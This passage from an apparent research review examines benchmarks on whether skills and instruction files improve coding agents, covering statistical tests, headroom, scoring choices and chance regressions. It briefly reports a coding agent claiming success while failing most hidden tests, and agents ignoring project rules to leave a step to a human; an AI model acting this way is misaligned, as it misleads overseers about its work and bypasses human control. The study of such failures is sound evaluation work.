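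According to the prompt for writing requirements, a requirement must not reveal the skill's methods, best practices or implementation patterns, but it must be complete enough for someone to do the work without hidden knowledge. Each requirement therefore names the exact files to change, the important edge cases and the conditions for success.

Another prompt has a model act as a test engineer and turn those conditions into at least ten automatic tests. The tests must run the agent's code and check its behaviour, because a keyword search would be easy to satisfy. A run's score is the share of tests it passes.

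Before each run, the researchers removed any skills already in the project. They added the skill under test only in the with-skill condition, and the requirement never mentioned it. They used four configurations: Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, Codex with Kimi-K2.6, Claude Code with Kimi-K2.6, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5. Each configuration attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, for a total of 98 × 10 × 4 = 3,920 pairs of runs.

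### What SWE-Skills-Bench found

The average score was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. The two scores were identical in 69.2% of pairs, including some in which neither run was perfect.

Han and colleagues judge each skill with an exact sign-flip test. For each of the skill's ten requirements, they calculate the change in score, averaged over the four configurations. If the skill had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore recalculates the average of the ten changes under all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. If a skill improved the scores on all ten requirements, only two combinations (all positive and all negative) would be as extreme, giving a p-value of about 0.002.

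At a significance threshold of 0.05, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no significant effect. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, as many as five would be expected to pass that threshold by chance, so finding six is weak evidence that any particular one has a real effect. Four of the six changed scores by less than 5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The other two, viper-configuration and asyncio-patterns, had much larger effects, in the same direction in all four configurations.

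The skill viper-configuration raised scores by 17.7 percentage points on average. Viper is a library that Go programs use to read their settings. The requirements included behaviour such as letting an environment variable override a setting from a file. With the skill, agents used Viper in all 40 runs. Without it, they used Viper in 20 of 40 and often wrote their own code instead, which passed the agents' tests but failed the verifier's. In one example, the score rose from 26.7% to 93.3%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may favour particular implementations, and tests derived from a skill about Viper could favour Viper.

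The asyncio-patterns skill, which covers a Python library for handling several operations at once, lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%. Scores fell on eight of its ten requirements, and each configuration lost an average of 16 to 19 percentage points. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to broad guidance that matched the tasks poorly.

Another large loss came on a task that asked for four workflow files in a folder named ci. The skill github-actions-templates contained a template for almost exactly that kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different location. With the skill, Haiku 4.5 put the files there, so the verifier could not find them, and the score fell from 100% to 12.5%. Among the 118 pairs where the score fell by at least 50 pp, files were misplaced or missing in 39 of the runs with a skill and in none of the matching runs without one.

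The other 92 skills showed no significant effect, but they may still help, because a test with ten requirements and single runs would often miss a benefit of a few points. The skill vitest-unit-testing raised scores by an average of 10.1 percentage points, and even that was not statistically significant. Most of its gain came from one configuration, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, which usually failed to install the testing software without the skill. The other agents installed it on their own.

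A skill's result in one configuration poorly predicted its result in another, with correlations between pairs of configurations ranging from −0.11 to 0.21 across the 98 skills. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the agent using it. The correlations would also be low if most of the differences were noise, and the two explanations can't be told apart from single runs.

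The first version of SWE-Skills-Bench covered 49 skills and about 565 tasks, using only Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and pass/fail scoring. The pass rate rose from 89.8% without skills to 91.0% with them, and 39 of the 49 skills made no difference. Papers that cite this version often mention its largest gain, 30 pp for a skill on calculating financial risk, which came from three extra passes in ten tasks. In the October version, the same skill with the same agent showed a change of −0.4 pp. The tasks and scoring had also changed, but the difference between the two results is a good reason not to rely on a gain measured from ten pairs of single runs.

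### Generating test tasks for any skill

A fixed benchmark cannot help someone who has just written a new skill. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, address this by generating tasks from whatever skill the user supplies. They all work at Tessl, which runs a skill registry, and they took their list of skills from it.

One agent works out what the skill needs to run, such as command-line tools or a database. Another writes a realistic request, prepares the input files and writes two hidden scoring guides. A third discards tasks that cannot run or that reveal how they will be scored. An agent then attempts each task with and without the skill, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the results. In the with-skill condition, the researchers tell the agent that relevant skills are available, so the comparison measures how much a skill helps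 once the agent knows to use it.

One scoring guide measures goal completion, which is whether the agent produced what the user asked for. The other measures instruction following, which is whether the agent followed the skill's method, including its choice of libraries, naming rules and required steps.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues applied the method to about 500 skills and 1,000 tasks in 19 configurations. Averaged over the configurations, the instruction-following score rose 25 points with skills, from 46 to 71 out of 100, and the goal-completion score rose 5.5 points, from 84 to 90. Their overall score weights the two equally, so instruction following accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall gain.

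That score therefore measures obedience to the skill much more than useful work. An agent without the skill can follow the skill's instructions only by coincidence, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues call such an improvement "expected by construction". A skill that required pointless formatting would also produce a large gain in this score.

Obedience and usefulness sometimes overlap, though. One of their tasks asks the agent to repair a script that uses an outdated command for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Using the new command counts as instruction following, but the script also won't work without it. And when a company writes a skill to enforce its own conventions, instruction following is the right measure.

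The 5.5 points are a better estimate of how much skills help with the user's request. Many agents had little room to improve, though. Opus 4.8, for instance, went from 93.3 to 97.5. The grader may also be biased, because it sees the agent's logs and can probably tell which runs had the skill.

### Why SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench disagree

The two benchmarks differ in many ways at once.

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
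|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Volunteers | Generated from the skills |
| Number of tasks | 87 | 980 |
| Subject | Eight fields | Software engineering |
| Skills | High-scoring, matched to each task | 98 public skills |
| Tasks that agents solve unaided | Rejected in review | Kept |
| Runs per task and condition | Three | One |
| Score for a run | All checks must pass | Share of checks passed |
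| Average without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Average with skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

The choice of models is not the main reason for the disagreement. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which account for three of the four configurations in SWE-Skills-Bench, gained 20.6 and 11.5 percentage points when Li and colleagues tested them on SkillsBench.

The subject of the tasks makes more difference. On the 16 software-engineering tasks in SkillsBench, the lift is 11.6 pp, and half of that comes from one task, llm-prefix-cache-replay. The other 15 gained about 6 pp on average. Removing the best task after seeing the results biases the estimate downward, but it shows how much the software figure depends on that task. For software alone, the disagreement may be closer to 6 pp against 0 than to 17 pp against 0.

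#### Headroom

Without skills, agents scored 66 pp below a perfect score on SkillsBench but only 23 pp below on SWE-Skills-Bench. Skills closed about a quarter of that gap on SkillsBench. Closing the same share on SWE-Skills-Bench would have raised scores by about 6 pp. The smaller room for improvement could therefore account for a large part of the difference between the two benchmarks' gains, but it doesn't explain why scores on SWE-Skills-Bench rose by only 0.3 pp instead of 6 pp.

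This calculation assumes that lift grows in proportion to headroom, which is often false. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest baseline on SkillsBench, 16.0%, and gained the least. In the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench, the agent solved 36.4% of the tasks for a spreadsheet skill and 50% of those for a build-tool skill without using either skill, and it solved the same percentages with them.

#### Pass/fail and partial scores

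Pass/fail scoring can make a small improvement look large. One SkillsBench task requires the agent to find the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary. An agent that gets everything right except the distance passes seven of eight checks but scores zero. If a skill corrects the distance, the score rises by 100 percentage points with pass/fail scoring and by 12.5 percentage points with partial credit.

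Pass/fail scoring can also hide an improvement. A skill that takes an agent from passing two of eight checks to passing six adds 50 percentage points under partial scoring but nothing under pass/fail scoring.

The first version of SWE-Skills-Bench used pass/fail scoring and still found a lift of only 1.2 pp, which is some evidence that scoring is not the main cause. It is a weak test, because the agent's pass rate was already almost 90% without skills. Rescoring existing runs from both benchmarks with both methods would be a better test, and would require no new runs where the results of individual checks are still available.

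#### Well-matched skills and selected tasks

In SkillsBench, each task comes with a good skill already chosen to fit it. Dong and colleagues call this an upper bound on what skills contribute, and Li and colleagues also describe their setting as optimistic.

Results on tasks that were not designed around the skills are much closer to those of SWE-Skills-Bench. In *SkillsVote* (2026), giving agents a curated library of open-source skills raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 4.0 for GPT-5.4 mini, but lowered it by 1.7 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the library helped only GPT-5.4 mini. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the benefits shrink substantially when agents must search large collections and use general-purpose skills. Agents in these studies had to find a skill as well as use it, so a small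 gain could reflect poor searching or a poor match between skill and task.

In SWE-Skills-Bench, each requirement comes from the skill itself, so the skill is always about the right subject and a poor match doesn't fully explain the results. The skill may still be too broad, or contain advice that the agent would have followed anyway.

Task selection raises SkillsBench's average improvement, because its reviewers reject tasks that agents solve unaided and look for a difference between runs with and without the skill. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare how well agents use skills, since other tasks would add cost and little information. But estimating how much the selection adds to the average of 16.6 percentage points requires knowing how many of the 313 rejected candidates were excluded for this reason, and how much the skills improved results on them.

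The skills also differ in form. SkillsBench installs whole folders, which may include scripts, while the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench added only the main SKILL.md document. *FinSkillBench* points out that gains from skills with scripts should not be read as gains from knowledge alone. In Li and colleagues' ten most successful tasks, a ready-made script was one of the features that seemed to matter, including on the llm-prefix-cache-replay task.

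#### What the task description already contains

A skill can only add what the agent lacks, and the task requirements in SWE-Skills-Bench leave out very little. In one published example, the agent must make PyTorch, a machine-learning library, accept more types of unsigned integers. The requirements name the four files to modify, list the operations to extend, explain how each should behave, and recommend small additions to existing tables over rewriting the underlying code. That recommendation is close to what a skill might teach, although the requirements are not supposed to reveal the skill's methods. In the first version of the benchmark, the agent solved every task for this skill with or without it.

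*SkillRevise* (2026) also notes that prompts in the benchmark's hard subset often name files, tests or behaviour specific to the issue. The success of viper-configuration fits this explanation, because its requirements described the behaviour the program needed, and agents without the skill chose the library that provides it only half the time.

SkillsBench sometimes has the opposite problem. Zhang and Long found three tasks whose verifiers enforce rules or definitions that appear in the skill but not in the instruction:

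- The earthquake task accepts a distance only if it is within 0.01 km of the reference value. The skill names the map projection that produces this value, and the instruction does not. Of the three methods Zhang and Long tried, only that projection passed.
- A protein-analysis task asks for spreadsheet formulas, but the verifier reads only the stored results. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without passed three.
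- A flood-risk task does not say what counts as a flood. The skill gives the official definition and explains how to apply it.

The leak check looks for answers, so it did not catch these rules. They may still be useful to know, since someone who builds spreadsheets in code should know to store the calculated results. But an agent without the skill can do competent work and still fail because nobody told it what the verifier would require.

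Scores on these three tasks rose by an average of 68.4 pp. The tasks account for 17% of the total lift in Zhang and Long's data, and removing them lowers the average lift modestly, from 17.6 to 15.3 pp. However, Zhang and Long do not consider their audit exhaustive. They name the two tasks with the next-largest lifts, llm-prefix-cache-replay and an intrusion-detection task, as the next to examine.

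#### What would settle the question

The choice of models cannot account for most of the gap, and scoring probably doesn't either. Headroom could explain perhaps 10 pp, if skills close a similar share of the headroom in both benchmarks. The three tasks with hidden rules explain about 2 pp. These two figures overlap, because a task with a hidden rule also has a low baseline and therefore plenty of headroom, so they should not be added together.

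SkillsBench has better skills, tasks chosen to need them and less explicit instructions, so any combination of these could produce its larger lift. Separating their effects would require changing one at a time, for example by rerunning SWE-Skills-Bench with shorter requirements but the same skills and tests. Zhang and Long have published corrected instructions that state the hidden rules in the three tasks that had them, but they have not yet run agents with these instructions.

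Replacing the skills in SkillsBench with ordinary public ones would test the effect of skill quality. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) did part of this experiment in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They ran one agent, OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks from both benchmarks, and for each original skill they added up to five public skills with similar descriptions. To collect failures, they looked for cases where the agent passed without a skill and failed with one. They found 20 candidates in SkillsBench and 50 in SWE-Skills-Bench, which has almost six times as many tasks in the versions they used. SkillsBench had more candidates per task, so its larger lift must come mainly from skills turning failures into successes more often, which these counts do not cover.

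## Experiments on instruction files in code repositories

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md is in an agent's context from the start, whereas the agent may never open a skill. The null baseline is the same repository (the project's code and documents) without that file.

Developers write these files because an agent starts work without the project knowledge that a human contributor picks up from colleagues and code reviews. Companies that make agents recommend the practice, and many harnesses have a command, usually /init, that tells the agent to write the file. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. About three quarters of projects had rules on code conventions, nearly as many had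 rules on building the software, and half had a rule about verifying work before declaring it finished.

Deleting CLAUDE.md may not remove the agent's instructions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only when there is no CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki found 1,540 repositories in which CLAUDE.md merely points to AGENTS.md. If an experimenter deleted only CLAUDE.md from one of these, Claude Code would read AGENTS.md instead, and the agent would get the same instructions in both arms.

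### Success and cost with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the researchers could test only model-written files on this set. They built the second set, CTXBench, from 138 past changes to 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. A model wrote the task descriptions and new tests, and the researchers checked them by hand.

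On CTXBench, each agent attempted every task once with no instruction file, once with one generated by its own initialisation command, and once with the developers' file. A task counted as solved only if all its tests passed.

| Tasks and agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTXBench, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| CTXBench, Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
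| CTXBench, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| CTXBench, Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| CTXBench, average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite, average | 48.8% | 48.3% | not available |

No average differs significantly from its no-file baseline. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones, by about 4 percentage points (p = 0.038). The paper gives this gap as 7%, which is the relative difference.

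The 2.4 pp gain from developers' files has a p-value of 0.21. This result is roughly compatible with any true effect from a 1 pp loss to a 6 pp gain, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The increase in cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. With an instruction file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.1 mini also used steps to look for the instruction file and reread it, although its text was already in the context.

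Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the original change had modified. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent, even though many of the files describe the layout of the code.

One explanation is that the files repeat what an agent can learn from the repository. To test this, the researchers deleted the other documentation and reran three of the agents. Model-written files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, but it supports the explanation and means a file's measured effect depends on what else the baseline agent can read.

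### Always present or retrieved on demand

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also varied how the text reached the agent. The agent had either no file, the whole AGENTS.md in its prompt throughout, or a folder of pages on separate topics with a hint to consult them when needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with three attempts per task in each condition, giving 288 scored runs from three Python projects.

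| Agent | No file | Whole file | Selective retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |
| Codex | 30 of 51 (58.8%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a large effect. In Khatri's own simulation, a design with 17 tasks detected a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting an effect of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The retrieval condition also confounds content with method of delivery, because for two of the three projects the pages held about 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md.

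Agents solved most tasks either every time or never. On six of the 15 shared tasks, one agent succeeded only some of the time, while the other always succeeded or always failed, so a task that leaves room for one agent to improve may not leave room for another.

Khatri also read the failures that came closest to passing. In one, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code instead retried after a failure. Khatri attributes the failures to a lack of programming skill rather than a lack of knowledge about the project. This explanation is based on only a handful of cases, but it fits the finding that instruction files mostly repeat information that is already available.

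### Savings in time and tokens

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that these files made an agent faster. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small past changes from 10 repositories, with and without AGENTS.md. With the file, median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%) and median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (16.6%).

They did not measure whether the changes were correct. They inspected the outputs of 50 tasks to rule out empty or trivial work, but an agent can also finish sooner by skipping a necessary check, so the saving is a benefit only if the success rate does not fall.

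The result is also hard to reconcile with Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that developers' files raised the average cost of Codex with GPT-5.2 from $0.38 to $0.54. The difference more likely comes from the choice of files and tasks than from the choice of agent. Lulla and colleagues kept only files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, and only changes of at most 100 lines. Khatri suggests that the results differed because one study used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with two models. Nobody has yet run both sets of tasks with the same measures.

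Khatri's data include a plausible example of a file saving time. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by running it. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with selective retrieval. Average duration fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it and 2,032 with selective retrieval. However, Khatri noticed this pattern after the fact, in five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

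Small timing experiments need repeated runs. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, tested a twelve-line AGENTS.md with GitHub's Copilot agent. In a single pair of runs on the harder task, the agent appeared to be 44% slower and cost 41% more with the file. After five runs per condition, the foundation concluded that that comparison had been misleading.

### Following instructions and benefiting from them

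Agents in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues mostly did what the files asked. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Yet they did not solve significantly more tasks. Whether agents follow a file is therefore separate from whether the file helps the user. Shaposhnikov and colleagues made a similar distinction for skills, with one score for instruction following and another for goal completion.

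McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured only whether Claude Code followed an instruction. The instruction was to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", which has no effect on how the program runs. Claude Code wrote the comment in none of 524 functions without an instruction file, and in 67.7% of 529 functions with a 250-line file. The instruction therefore had a very large effect on the agent's behaviour even though it could not help the agent solve the task. Compliance ranged from 45.1% to 84.4% across tasks, but the file's length and the instruction's position in it made no detectable difference.

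Few instructions have a compliance rate of zero when the agent isn't given them. An agent may comply almost perfectly with a rule to run the tests before finishing because it would have run them anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, therefore labels its rules by whether they match, oppose or are neutral to what agents do unprompted.

Agents also follow some kinds of rule much better than others. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI contributions. Compliance with rules that add a step, such as verifying the work, varied by agent. No agent complied with rules to withhold its contribution or leave a step to a human, although the result for leaving a step to a human comes from only nine or ten runs per agent.

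Agents can follow instructions better without doing better work. *TellOnce* (2026) tests ways of applying a user's past corrections. Showing agents only the relevant rules reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points, but task scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

Following a rule can also do harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of general rules, a neutral file of the same length, or no file. Codex passed 99.0% of hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

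Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks, though Dhuri had not planned this. One rule was to use idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request, and the other was to do exactly what the task required. Three agents kept to the task, while Codex made the keys a requirement. Codex's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported success while failing more than half of the hidden tests. Those 11 steps came from four projects, each run once, so the frequency is uncertain. A team that wanted the keys might prefer Codex's version, but the hidden tests checked for what the task required.

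### General rules and system prompts

Many standing prompts contain general advice rather than facts about a project. Khatri's test of Claude Code partly measures the effect of adding such advice, because it compared the harness's default system prompt with the same prompt plus appended text. The addition produced one more success in 45 runs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. Expert-written rules improved a coding agent's pass rate by 13.8 pp, but so did randomly chosen rules. If the researchers had compared the expert rules only with no rules, the gain would have seemed to depend on the experts' choices. The rules that helped individually were all prohibitions, such as not restructuring unrelated code, and those that did harm were all positive directions, such as following the code style. The gain is probably smaller on ordinary tasks,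 because the researchers used a "discriminative" subset of a software benchmark.

Developers can also have a program search for a good prompt. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared one such prompt, with 16 sections, against no rules on 40 programming tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. With the prompt, average code length fell from 1,041 characters to 454. The researchers then removed one category of rules at a time. Removing the rules about output format lengthened the code by 153 characters, the most of any category, while removing the rules about process and budgets shortened it slightly. Together, the six categories account for only about 325 of the 587 characters saved, so some rules probably overlap or work in combination. This is strong evidence that the prompt changed the model's output, but the shorter code is an improvement only if it still works.

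### The best case for instruction files

Defenders of instruction files can accept most of these results. One developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) read Gloaguen and colleagues' work as support for good AGENTS.md files. Osmani (2026), in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, argues that hand-written files help only when they contain information an agent cannot find in the code, such as a tool's quirks or an unusual convention. Gloaguen and colleagues give similar advice.

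Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports the best results. Vercel, which develops the website framework Next.js, tested agents on Next.js features that were missing from the models' training data. Agents passed 53% of the time without documentation, as The Decoder reports, and 100% with a compressed index of the documentation in AGENTS.md. When the same information was in a skill, they passed at most 79% of the time.

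Next.js' later *AI Agent Evaluations* covers 21 tasks and several models. With AGENTS.md, the share of tasks passed rose from 71% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 86% to 95%, or two tasks, for GPT 5.4. New Next.js projects have included an AGENTS.md by default since March 2026, according to Next.js (2026).

Vercel's result is good evidence that an instruction file can help when the model lacks the necessary facts. But Vercel compared agents with and without documentation on tasks that depended on it, so the result is weak evidence about a typical file of build commands and style rules. The advantage should also shrink once models learn the new features in training.

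Defenders also argue that instruction files have benefits that a test of isolated fixes cannot detect. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote their tests to accept any implementation that solves the task, so a patch can pass even if it ignores the team's naming rules or uses an unwelcome library. Commit messages, the short notes that accompany each change, do not affect the tests either, though Zarzycki found that 36.7% of the files with rules about commit messages required one particular format. The pass rate will not show whether a file spares reviewers from asking for such corrections.

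So far, the evidence for these benefits is weak. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team that added a rule whenever an agent made a mistake. The team saw no recurrence of those mistakes in 11 later sessions, and reviewers reported spending less time on mechanical problems. But there were no comparable sessions without the rules, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes would have recurred anyway. A better test would give reviewers patches from agents with and without the file, not tell them which were which, and count the corrections they request before accepting each patch.

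## Tasks gained, tasks lost and chance

When an agent attempts each task once without a skill and once with it, the skill lift depends only on the tasks where the two results differ:

skill lift = (gains − regressions) / number of tasks

On 100 tasks, a skill with 6 gains and 1 regression has a lift of 5 percentage points, and so does a skill with 25 gains and 20 regressions. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of whether agents benefit from corrected experience, also calculates the share of tasks whose result changed, (gains + regressions) / number of tasks. That share is 7% for the first skill and 45% for the second.

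Some results would change even if nobody had added a skill, so the counts also have to be compared with chance.

### The Regression Tax study

In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted gains and regressions on 94 questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA-Pro) and 392 spreadsheet-editing tasks (SpreadsheetBench). They tested OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs (486 tasks × 4 conditions × 3 agents).

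To build the libraries, an analyst program extracted recurring causes of failure from the runs without skills. Skill-writing tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, and Tank and Nama themselves each turned the same findings into skills. The agents repeated the same benchmarks with these skills, so the gains may be larger than they would be on new tasks.

Across the 18 comparisons there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library broke at least two tasks, and one broke 41. Six of the comparisons show the range of results:

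| Benchmark and agent | Source of skill-writing tool | Gains | Regressions | Lift in pp (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA-Pro, Claude Code | Anthropic | 10 | 2 | +8.5 (1.5 to 15.5) | 0.039 |
| OfficeQA-Pro, Claude Code | OpenAI | 12 | 7 | +5.3 (−3.7 to 14.3) | 0.359 |
| OfficeQA-Pro, OpenCode | Tank and Nama | 15 | 6 | +9.6 (0.2 to 18.9) | 0.078 |
| OfficeQA-Pro, Codex | Anthropic | 17 | 15 | +2.1 (−9.7 to 13.9) | 0.860 |
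| SpreadsheetBench, Codex | OpenAI | 30 | 27 | +0.8 (−3.0 to 4.5) | 0.791 |
| SpreadsheetBench, Claude Code | OpenAI | 63 | 20 | +11.0 (6.5 to 15.4) | below 0.001 |

With Claude Code on OfficeQA-Pro, the skills from OpenAI's tool gained more tasks than those from Anthropic's, but they also broke more, so their lift was smaller. Counting only gains would have reversed the ranking. But the difference in lift is three tasks out of 94, which could easily be chance.

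### Three proposed causes of regressions

Tank and Nama compared the logs of all 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro with the logs of the matching successful runs. They attribute 59 to "grounding displacement", in which a skill leads the agent to the wrong input. One question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent read 549 and 407 from the documents and correctly answered 142. With skills, it read 949 for 1934, subtracted correctly and answered 542.

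They attribute another 14 regressions to "skill-description osmosis", in which the agent never opens a skill but the descriptions in its prompt change what it does. On a question about customs duties, Claude Code correctly answered 37.708% without skills. With each of the three libraries available, it answered 38.757%, though it opened none of the skills. Some descriptions contained words such as "revised" and "customs", which may have pointed the agent towards a revised figure.

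The third proposed cause is "verification displacement", in which a skill's procedure replaces a check the agent would otherwise have made on its answer. Only three regressions showed this, and all three also involved a grounding error. The remaining five regressions fitted none of the categories.

Tank and Nama argue that the customs answer was not a random slip, because it was the same with three separately written libraries. But all three comparisons use the same single run without skills. If the agent usually answers 38.757% even without skills, and happened to get the question right in that one run, the results would look the same. Rerunning the question several times without skills would show which explanation is right. Tank and Nama also recommend testing agents with only the skill descriptions, but they did not run that condition.

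The labels are also uncertain because one author assigned all of them from the logs. They are best read as hypotheses about why skills do harm.

Another problem with the spreadsheet results is that the grader failed some correct answers, because it recalculated formulas with a program that lacked some Excel functions. Among the runs with skills, Tank and Nama found 663 that had failed and had a formula in the graded cells. When they recalculated these in a full spreadsheet program, 226 were correct.

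This correction raised Codex's pass rates with skills from about 67% to 78–79%, but Tank and Nama did not regrade the runs without skills, whose pass rate was 65.8%. Comparing that figure with the corrected ones would credit the skills with an improvement that came from fixing the grader. Tank and Nama also treat the 226 cases as evidence that skills should teach agents to check their output. This is unconvincing because the agents' formulas were already correct.

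### Regressions from a skill that does nothing

A regression in one pair of runs does not prove that the skill did harm. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time and an inert skill leaves that rate unchanged. A regression requires a pass without the skill, with probability 1/2, and a failure with it, also with probability 1/2. If the runs are independent, the probability of both is

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

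A gain is equally likely, so on 100 such tasks the inert skill would produce about 25 gains and 25 regressions. In the notation used earlier for expected success, the chance of a regression on task x is μ₀(x) × [1 − μ₁(x)]. This chance is 9% if the agent passes 90% of the time both with and without the skill. It is zero only if the agent never passes without the skill or always passes with it.

Zhang points out that the 25% assumes the runs are independent. If the same random events affected both runs, the chance of a regression could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, even if the success rates stayed the same. So the number of regressions depends partly on how the experimenter pairs the runs, and it doesn't measure the share of tasks that the skill makes worse.

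Running each task three times in each condition does not solve the problem. With a 50% success rate, the agent passes 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its three runs with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The chance that both conditions have the same number of passes is

(1/8)² + (3/8)² + (3/8)² + (1/8)² = 20/64

In the other 44/64 of cases, one condition does better, and it is equally likely to be either one, so the inert skill appears to lower performance with probability 22/64, or about 34%. This is higher than the 25% for single runs because ties are less common with three runs. Testing more tasks would give a more precise estimate of the 34%, but would not bring it closer to the true share of harmed tasks, which is zero.

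Zhang suggests calculating a range of plausible effects for each task instead. An experimenter could then report the share of tasks where the skill almost certainly hurt performance and the share where it may have. None of the studies in Zhang's review reports either figure.

Zhang and Long looked for real harm in the SkillsBench records. The agent did worse with the skill than without it in 206 of 1,531 combinations of a task and an agent configuration, most of which had three runs in each condition. When they randomly reassigned the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within each combination, an average of 368 combinations showed a loss. The real data therefore contain fewer losses than chance would produce if no skill had any effect. The benchmark could still contain a few harmful skills among many helpful ones.

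A second test gives better evidence that the skill did some real harm, though far less than it first appeared to. Zhang and Long set aside one run from each condition and used the remaining runs to find combinations where the skill seemed to do damage. These combinations showed an average loss of 55.6 pp in the runs used to find them, but only 6.9 pp in the runs set aside, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.9.

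Chance can mislead anyone who decides from a few runs which skills to switch off. Zhang and Long tested a rule that uses a skill only if the agent scores below 80% without it. On the runs used to make its decisions, the rule appeared to add 2.65 pp compared with always using the skills. The apparent gain rose to 3.5 pp after they shuffled the labels, which removed any real skill effect. On runs not used for the decisions, the rule added 0.02 pp. Choosing whichever condition had scored better for each combination lowered the average by 1.65 pp on such runs.

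### The noise floor

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, incidentally measured how often results differ by chance. It compared agents with and without a simulated user who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts used identical setups in both conditions. For one model, the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). For another model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

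Chance is another possible explanation for some of Tank and Nama's results. Codex opened a skill file on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet its results changed on 51 to 57 of the 392 tasks (13% to 15%) with each library. Tank and Nama count gains of this kind as evidence that skill descriptions help even when agents never open the skills. But the rate of change is only slightly higher than in *WatchPoint*, where nothing relevant had changed. The tasks and models differ, so only repeating Codex's own baseline could show how much of the change was due to chance.

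A steady total can hide this variation. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran one agent twice on XBOW's 104 web-hacking tasks. The agent solved 70 tasks each time, but its results differed between runs on 22 tasks.

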